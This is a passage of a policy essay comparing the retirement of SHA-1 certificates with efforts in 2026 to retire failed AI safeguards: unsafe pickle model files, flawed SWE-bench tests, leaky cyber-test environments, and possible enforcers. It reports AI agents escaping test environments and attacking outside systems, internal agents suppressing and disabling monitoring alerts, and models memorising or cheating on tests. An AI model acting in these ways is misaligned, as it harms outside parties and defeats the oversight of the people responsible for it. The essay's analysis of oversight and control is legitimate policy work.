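The refusal did not cover every case. A flaw published in April 2026 affected the Trainer, the part of transformers that developers use to train models. With PyTorch below 2.6, the Trainer still opened one kind of saved file without any restriction, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-1839*. Hugging Face fixed this in a test release of transformers version 5.

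OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published on 27 January, describes a second flaw in restricted mode, with a severity of 8.8, that a malicious file could exploit. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10. The minimum version that transformers had set in 2025 did not protect against it, because versions 2.6 to 2.9 met that minimum and had the flaw.

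Two failures in nine months suggest that the restricted mode is a stopgap. It still runs instructions from an untrusted file and is safe only if every permitted instruction is handled correctly, whereas a safetensors file contains no instructions. Random serial numbers were a similar stopgap for MD5.

### How much pickle is left

The latest usage figures, from March 2025, predate the refusal in transformers. Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, of which 44.9% contained a pickle file. They found that 21% of models existed only in pickle. These pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

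Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising. That figure overstates the danger, because 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and much of the software may have opened that safer format instead. The other 400 million or so came from repositories with only pickle files, so users had no safer version to choose, though most of these files were surely harmless.

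When Mozilla switched SHA-1 off in Firefox, fewer than one connection in a thousand still used it. When PyTorch restricted pickle, about a fifth of popular models had no alternative to pickle. PyTorch could do this only because the restricted mode still opened most of those models. Refusing pickle altogether would have broken far more than any browser did in 2017.

The clean-up was still going on in April 2026, when Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, another tool for running models, was only just switching some of its loading code to the restricted mode (*Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*). Hugging Face and the PyTorch developers are working on using safetensors inside PyTorch itself, which might eventually leave ordinary users little reason to save weights in pickle.

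### The same steps, without a ban on issuance

| | SHA-1 certificates | Pickle model files |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness public | 2005 | 2011 |
| Replacement available | 2001 | September 2022 |
| Software warns of the change | Chrome, from late 2014 | PyTorch, from version 2.4 |
| Ban on making new ones | 1 January 2016 | None |
| Software refuses by default | January to May 2017 | PyTorch from January 2025, for functions not on its list |

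Unsafe model files could be retired for the same reasons as SHA-1 certificates. A browser can detect which hash function a CA used, and a library can tell a pickle file from a safetensors file, so neither check requires judging anyone's intentions. Both had a sound replacement. Most model loading goes through a few libraries, mainly PyTorch and transformers, much as most web traffic goes through a few browsers.

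Pickle was easier to deal with than SHA-1 in one respect. A site owner acting alone could not guard against forged certificates. A malicious pickle file, however, endangers the people who open it and the systems they work on, so a company that accepts only safetensors is safe from such files whatever everyone else does. PyTorch and Hugging Face could therefore act separately, with no vote or common deadline.

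Anyone can create a pickle file without permission, which matters most for people with old software. Nobody could force people to update Chrome, but the ban on issuing SHA-1 certificates also protected those whose browsers still accepted them. Hugging Face could come close to a ban by refusing new pickle uploads, but it only scans them and warns users, and an attacker could offer the file on another site anyway.

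Plenty of old software is still in use. In the discussion *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not move to version 2.6 asked how to fix the flaw in 2.1.2. The user was told that a fix made little sense for such an old version and that the flaw did not matter to people who never load untrusted models. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* shows that two releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still supplied PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 in mid-2026, and lists both as vulnerable to the second flaw.

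Programmers can also turn off the protection in new software, as flair's did, and a library can turn it off for the people who use it. Browser makers allowed some exceptions for SHA-1, such as Chrome's temporary setting for companies, but a website could not turn off the check in its visitors' browsers.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face sets its own rules until the deal closes. The companies expect that to happen in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

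Nvidia would then control the Hub, which has more than three million models, and the transformers library. It could decide whether the Hub accepts pickle files and which versions of PyTorch the library refuses. It would not own safetensors or PyTorch. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, hosts PyTorch, and in April 2026 Hugging Face gave it the safetensors trademark, code repository and governance. However, two Hugging Face employees still lead safetensors from day to day, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that Hugging Face's staff will join Nvidia.

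Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the Hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's chips. The company also says its engineers can improve the platform's safety. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the Hub, and in March 2025 some of its models there were available only as pickle files. Before banning the format, it would have to convert its own files. Google was in a similar position when it set rules for CAs while running a CA itself.

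The purchase could also weaken the choke point even if no policy changed. Rival chip makers may become less willing to rely on the Hub once Nvidia owns it, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026). If they and their customers moved their models to other sites, Hugging Face's scanners would check fewer of the files that people load. PyTorch's default would still apply to the moved files, because it takes effect on the user's own computer wherever a file comes from.

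## Withdrawing faulty AI tests and test environments in 2026

PyTorch could restrict pickle files because most people open models with its software. But AI developers choose their own tests, and nothing automatically stops them from using one known to be faulty. Two faults became known in 2026, one in a popular coding test and the other in an environment where a contractor tested how well models could hack.

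### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real software. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects on GitHub. The model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Checks hidden from the model then test whether the problem is gone and everything else still works.

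Many of the original tasks were unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. AI developers then routinely quoted scores on it when they announced new models.

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the checks required details that were missing from the problem report. One task rejected any repair without a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the report. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that were not in the task description.

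These faults lower the score of a model that works honestly. Developers also train models on public code, which raises scores because the tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

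The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, so a model that had never seen the answers should have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score in February was 80.9%. By 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the model-testing company Vals AI. If that run covered all 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have been better at guessing what the checks required, or it may have remembered the answers, and the score doesn't show which.

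A pass can also overstate how good a repair is. In March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review repairs that had passed. The maintainers would not have merged many of them into their projects (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

### Who kept reporting the scores

OpenAI stopped publishing its own scores and recommended that other developers do the same, but some kept publishing theirs. Anthropic reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, according to Steel.dev's list of published results, *SWE-bench Verified*. There's AI For That's list, also called *SWE-bench Verified*, includes self-reported scores for Claude Opus 4.7 in April and for Qwen 3.7 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in May.

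Nobody could stop developers from reporting scores on the test, because they write their own announcements and OpenAI could not recall a test that anyone can download and run. Its advice was no more binding than the CA/Browser Forum's 2011 recommendation on SHA-1. Developers also had a legitimate reason to keep reporting scores, since buyers could compare them with those of older models.

Outside testers have some influence because they decide which results to show, but they were slow to use it. In September the research organisation Epoch AI labelled the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but kept the results online. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contained errors. Vals AI tested new models until September, then stopped because scores had become too high to be useful, a different reason from OpenAI's. The team behind the test still lists it on the SWE-bench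 website.

### The substitute fails too

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test developed by the company Scale AI. The non-profit Center for AI Safety used it to track AI progress on its public dashboard, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, someone who had audited all of SWE-Bench Pro reported on the forum LessWrong, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that the maintainers had not replied. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied the solution from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

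OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July, four and a half months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27% of the public tasks). Five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which may be too low because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed.

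OpenAI also had an interest in the test being withdrawn. Its coding agent had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's ranking, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's agent running Claude Opus 4.8. But others had published similar complaints before OpenAI did, so the case against the test did not depend on OpenAI.

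The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported the retraction as a call for the industry to build better benchmarks. OpenAI did not name a second substitute. CAs that stopped using SHA-1 could switch to SHA-256 and did not have to switch again five months later.

Coding tests affect safety indirectly, because developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI uses such tests to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In July, it warned that faulty tests can misrepresent "safety cases", the arguments that a model is safe enough to release. If a test rejects correct answers, a developer may underestimate its model's abilities and release it with too few safeguards.

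SWE-bench Verified should also have been easy to abandon. Developers only had to leave a score out of their announcements, and no customers would have lost service the way owners of old phones did when SHA-1 was retired. Several developers still reported the score, so a safeguard that is expensive to replace will probably be much harder to retire by recommendation alone.

### The failures of test isolation

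Developers also test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. They often switch off the model's filters to measure what it can do without them, and rely on the test environment to contain it. In several of these tests in 2026, models reached systems outside the environment.

Four developers had used the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023. According to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, it has about 45 employees. Irregular and its customers attributed the incidents to an error Irregular had made in setting up one test environment.

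| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic | Halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Disclosed three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI | Disclosed incidents at Irregular and at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Early August | Meta | Confirmed an incident at Irregular |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Announced that outside cyber tests had resumed |
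| 18 September | Google | Confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May |

The discovery followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of one of its own test environments. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its records of past tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic found the incidents and alerted Irregular, which told its other customers. Irregular, a security contractor, had therefore not noticed the fault for about two months.

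The network problem may have gone unnoticed partly because it rarely had consequences. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also had to complete most evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. Reading a sample of the records would almost certainly have missed the problem, but checking the network connection before each test could have found it without any model doing harm.

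The incident at the AI Security Institute was separate. The institute, a government body, had given the models internet access to make the test realistic. It detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

### The training pauses

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. For several weeks, it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk exercises remained suspended until Anthropic's staff could review them or install a better monitor.

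OpenAI announced another pause in late September, after an agent in training reached an outside service. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a developer can quickly withdraw a faulty environment that it owns. Anthropic had already done so in April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It froze all changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. A flagged exercise could return only after Anthropic had fixed and re-certified it. Even so, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty exercises in use.

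### Four disclosures of one fault

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers about the fault in late July, but the public learned of it over seven weeks. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault affected other customers. Google confirmed its involvement six weeks later.

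Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". But CyberScoop quoted the account on 17 August, a month before Google commented publicly. Either Irregular did not count Google as a relevant customer at the time, or it added the sentence about timing later.

A contractor works under confidentiality and depends on its customers for business, so it has good reasons to let them speak first. As a result, outsiders could not tell how far the fault had spread. With certificates, outsiders could search the public logs and find SHA-1 violations before the CA admitted them. No comparable record exists for cyber tests, and publishing full transcripts could help real attackers.

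Constantin argued that four developers losing control of four models would show what models can do, while one badly configured environment is a problem of managing a supplier. Irregular likewise wrote that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic disagreed in part. It blamed operational security, but also said its models were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal and may have explained away signs that the systems were real. It later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

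If Irregular is right, closing the connection solved the problem. On Anthropic's account, a sealed environment is necessary, but the models could behave the same way wherever they can reach outside systems. Anthropic's case is stronger, because the error explains why the models could reach those systems but not why some attacked them.

### Who decided the repairs were good enough

Irregular assessed its own repair, saying that it had resolved the issue before the first disclosure on 30 July and that no problems remained open. In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported this as something Irregular "has informed us" of and mentioned no check of its own. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*.

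Anthropic set conditions for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, so that the tester can find weaknesses.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because models facing an impossible task often look for other routes.
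- The instructions state what the model may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Reuters reported that the company resumed outside testing under the new conditions on 31 August. Anthropic was still planning an independent review of the incidents by METR, so it resumed testing before any outsider had reported on the repairs.

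Like a browser maker with a root programme, Anthropic can probably enforce these conditions, because it can deny its models to a tester that refuses them. But each developer controls only its own models, so a tester could meet Anthropic's conditions for Claude while using a weaker setup for another customer. Anthropic also has to inspect a test environment itself or trust the tester's report that it is sealed, whereas a browser can read the hash function in every certificate it receives.

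Irregular, the shared contractor, could in principle have made up for this, since a repair there protects all its customers at once. Few other organisations can do this kind of work, and Antena 3 named METR and Apollo Research as two. But Irregular sells a service to the developers and has no authority over how they test elsewhere.

### No common standard by November

In August OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, independent testers and other developers "in the coming weeks" to strengthen shared practices. Irregular promised a white paper, and OpenAI planned to contribute to it. By early November, neither promise appears to have led to a common standard.

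Existing guidance did not fill the gap. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a July guide to evaluations, mentions configuring isolated environments but refers readers to other documents for details. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a technical report on managing cyber risks, but it dates from February, before the incidents.

The main unsettled question is whether models should have internet access during cyber tests. Semafor reported that Irregular cut off access entirely after the incidents. In its own account, Irregular argued that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted area. The AI Security Institute has also defended realistic access. A blanket ban would be easy to check, but it could lead testers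 to underestimate what a model can do in the real world.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further activity by its agents on outside websites. The New York Times, quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. This does not prove that the August measures failed, since a developer can find an incident long after it happened. The same month METR tested how well OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally. thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #192*, summed up the result as "More work left to do".

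At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure. He said the fix was "actually very straightforward" and that Irregular had made it the same day. He must have meant the day of the discovery in July, since the Google incidents dated from May. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he had still disclosed few technical details, so other testers could learn little about how to check their own environments for the same mistake.

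## Who could enforce the retirement of a failed AI safeguard

The same faulty test environment caught out four developers in 2026, and each of them decided for itself what counted as a repair. Browser makers had handled SHA-1 differently. They named the hash function, set dates and then refused certificates that still used it. Six features of the certificate system let them do this:

- The browser checked a certificate on every encrypted connection, so a refusal took effect wherever people used the browser.
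- Software could read the defect, because a field in each certificate names the hash function.
- A sound replacement, SHA-256, had existed since 2001.
- A handful of companies kept the lists of trusted CAs that mattered.
- Certificates expired, mostly within about three years, so old ones disappeared without anyone having to find them.
- Browser makers could exclude a CA that cheated, as they did with WoSign.

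Browser makers saved the most work because their software could read the defect in the certificate itself. Firefox could reject a SHA-1 certificate without judging anyone's conduct, whereas Mozilla had to judge WoSign's and needed about ten weeks to investigate the company and decide what to do about it.

Most AI safeguards have no such field. A filter is often itself a model, and how well it works depends on what people try on it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was hard to know whether test results are very informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were getting less accurate as systems became more complex.

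A rule could specify simple facts about a safeguard, such as which version of a filter is running or whether a test environment has a network connection. But a browser can check a certificate because it receives it, whereas outsiders can't see a filter that runs on the developer's own servers.

The existence of a replacement depends on the safeguard. The other five features depend on who does the enforcing:

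| Possible enforcer | Sees every use? | Can detect the defect? | Few of them? | Old versions lapse? | Can exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Yes | Often | One per model | Yes, when it replaces them | Only its own users |
| Cloud company | Only on its machines | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes, but customers can move |
| Chip supplier | No | No | Yes | Only as chips wear out | Only before a sale |
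| Model host | Only downloads from its site | File formats, seldom behaviour | Yes | No | Only from its site |
| App store | Only installed apps | Rarely | Yes | Partly, through app updates | Yes, but the website remains |
| European Commission | No | By investigation | One | No | Yes, from the EU market |

### Developers

Suppose researchers publish a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a filter meant to block help with cyberattacks, and several developers use the same filter design.

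A developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace the filter for all its users at once, including those who never update their devices. No browser maker had this much control, because outdated browsers kept accepting SHA-1 certificates until their users updated or replaced them.

The developer controls only its own model, though, and it polices itself, as if one company were both the CA and the browser. A developer that acts first can also lose customers, because a stricter filter blocks some legitimate work and customers tired of refusals can move to a competitor that still has the weak filter. CAs had the same problem with SHA-1. A common retirement date would remove the disadvantage, but no developer can set one for the others. OpenAI's advice to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores had little effect on its rivals.

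Safeguards that developers use internally are even harder for outsiders to check. The public learned of one fault from OpenAI, which reported in October that agents it used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

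### Cloud companies and chip suppliers

Many AI developers rent their computers from a few cloud companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that governments regulate AI through these companies. The companies would keep records on customers that use very large amounts of computing, help verify that those customers follow the rules, and in some cases refuse service to those that don't.

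In the example of the weak filter, a cloud company knows who rents its machines and roughly how heavily the machines are used. It does not normally know which filter a customer has put in front of its model, and customers would object if it read their confidential data to find out. Someone else, such as a regulator or an auditor, would have to establish that the filter was faulty. The cloud company could then set a date and cut the developer off.

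That threat is serious, because a developer can't easily move a large model to other machines at short notice. But carrying it out would cut off everyone who relies on the developer's products. Browser makers faced the same problem with large CAs and usually handled it by continuing to trust certificates issued before a set date. A cloud company could similarly refuse to provide new capacity for training while leaving existing services running.

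Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so they would be judging competitors or companies they partly own. A developer could avoid the rule by using its own data centres or finding a willing cloud company in another country. Cloud companies therefore seem better suited to carrying out a public authority's decision than to making one.

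There are fewer chip suppliers than cloud companies, but a supplier knows even less about what its customers do. It can refuse a sale. Once it sells a chip, the chip works for years whatever filter the owner uses. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips based on who and where the buyer is, which a seller can check. A supplier could threaten to withhold next year's chips from a developer with a bad filter, but someone would have to tell it about the filter. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, one company will be both the largest chip supplier and the owner of the largest site for sharing models.

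### Model hosts, app stores and models that nobody can recall

Hugging Face could refuse to host a model. It can tell from the file whether a model is in an unsafe format, but it would have to test each model to learn whether the model will help with a cyberattack.

Apple and Google, which run two of the main root programmes, also run the two main app stores for phones. A developer would lose many users if a store removed its app. But a chatbot app usually relies on a remote server, so the developer can change the filter after the store has approved the app, and people can open the same service in a browser.

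Retiring a failed safeguard is much harder with open-weight models. Their developers can train them to refuse dangerous requests and can supply a separate filter, but a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter and retrain the model until it stops refusing. If researchers find a flaw in the safeguards, the developer can publish a better version, but the old file still works, even offline, and anyone who has it can share it. An expiry date inside the file would not help, because the user controls the program that would check it.

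People who kept using old browsers risked being deceived by a forged certificate, so they had some reason to update. Someone who keeps an old open-weight model because its safeguards are weak may be the attacker, and so has a strong reason not to replace it. For open-weight models, the equivalent of the ban on issuing SHA-1 certificates has to apply before release, because no one can withhold the weights afterward.

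Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that is still roughly true, a developer that repairs the filter on a closed model may gain only a few months before an open model can do the same things without a filter. The estimate comes from general test scores, and the lag may be longer for a particular skill such as hacking. A few months can still be useful, for example if software makers use them to fix the flaws a new model can find.

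### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission comes closest to having a root programme's power to exclude. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. The office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

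Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argued that an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. The history of SHA-1 supports his argument, since browser makers enforced its retirement by refusing certificates that used it, without fining anyone.

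With these powers, the AI Office could probably deal with the weak filter at one company. It could evaluate the model, find the filter inadequate, demand a better one by a certain date and restrict the model if the company refused. But it would have to repeat this for every developer that used the same design. Microsoft, by contrast, bound all the CAs in its programme with one announcement in 2013. The Act gives developers of the most advanced models a general duty to address risks of large-scale harm, but I know of no provision for a list of safeguards that no longer satisfy it.

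A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Under the safety chapter, a developer has to update its report on a model if it has good reason to think its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. A broken filter could well be such a reason, but the developer is the first to decide whether it is.

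The AI Office also depends on others to report faults, whereas anyone could search the public logs of certificates. Engineers and contractors can report faults anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The complaints tool for the general public excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, so an outside researcher who broke the filter could not use it to report a breach of those duties. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, supports the AI Office and can send it formal alerts about dangerous models under the Act.

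### Four months of questions

The AI Office first used its new powers in August by sending formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

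In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including their number, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories urged EU leaders to see the process through, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

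By late November, the public record contained only questions. That is not very slow compared with the retirement of SHA-1, in which Microsoft gave CAs more than two years to stop issuing certificates. But Microsoft announced its dates at the start, and the Commission has announced none for any safeguard. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

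### American laws, promises and a lawsuit

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House in late September. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR described the steps as voluntary. The signatories gave nobody the authority to decide that one of their safeguards had failed or to set a date for replacing it.

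State laws go further on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties for violations. This should make failures easier to find, but the act does not set up a procedure for declaring a type of safeguard obsolete.

Two California bills, as drafted in 2025, were closer to the certificate system. SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models or their developers, and certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits. A certifier could have set a date for replacing a weak filter and withdrawn certification from a developer that kept it. But certification was voluntary, and developers who went without it would have given up only the legal protection. Strict certifiers might also have lost customers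 to lenient ones.

AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Mozilla did something comparable when it stopped accepting audits from the office that had examined WoSign. An auditor that knows others can reject its work has a reason to be careful, even when its customer would prefer otherwise.

California also went to court on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The state wants monitoring systems, secure test environments and $2,500 for each violation, according to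 *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

A judge who agreed with the suit against OpenAI could find a particular safeguard inadequate and order its replacement by a set date, which no voluntary accord allows. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and it might come years after the fault. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had identified. That is a weak defence of its own conduct, but it fairly describes the limits of a lawsuit, since other developers with similar environments would have no reason to change except the fear of being sued next.

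### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators could help with the largest obstacle, which is that outsiders cannot see most safeguards.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's permission to publish.

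Redactions can remove important evidence, as they did in an earlier project separate from this scheme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would give others a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

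The reason is plausible, but METR's readers have to trust METR, whereas people who followed the WoSign case could look up the certificates and timestamps themselves.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. With Anthropic's knowledge, METR published this disagreement, which most outside reviewers of AI companies could not have done a year earlier. But METR could not make Anthropic act as though the models had crossed the threshold.

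OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or how they work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers how the assessors work, including how disputes are settled and when the assessors can publish. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them and check whether monitoring would detect it.

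Many researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

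Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made similar criticisms and added that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over another matter. METR's assessment is also narrow. It covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, whereas METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour.

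Apollo's terms are better on publication. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the main gap for retiring a safeguard, because a developer may promise to replace a filter but keep using the old one.

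Financial ties are another difficulty. Anthropic will pay for evaluations by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's requirements, including holding no equity in the company under review. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but its staff may still be reluctant to upset a partner.

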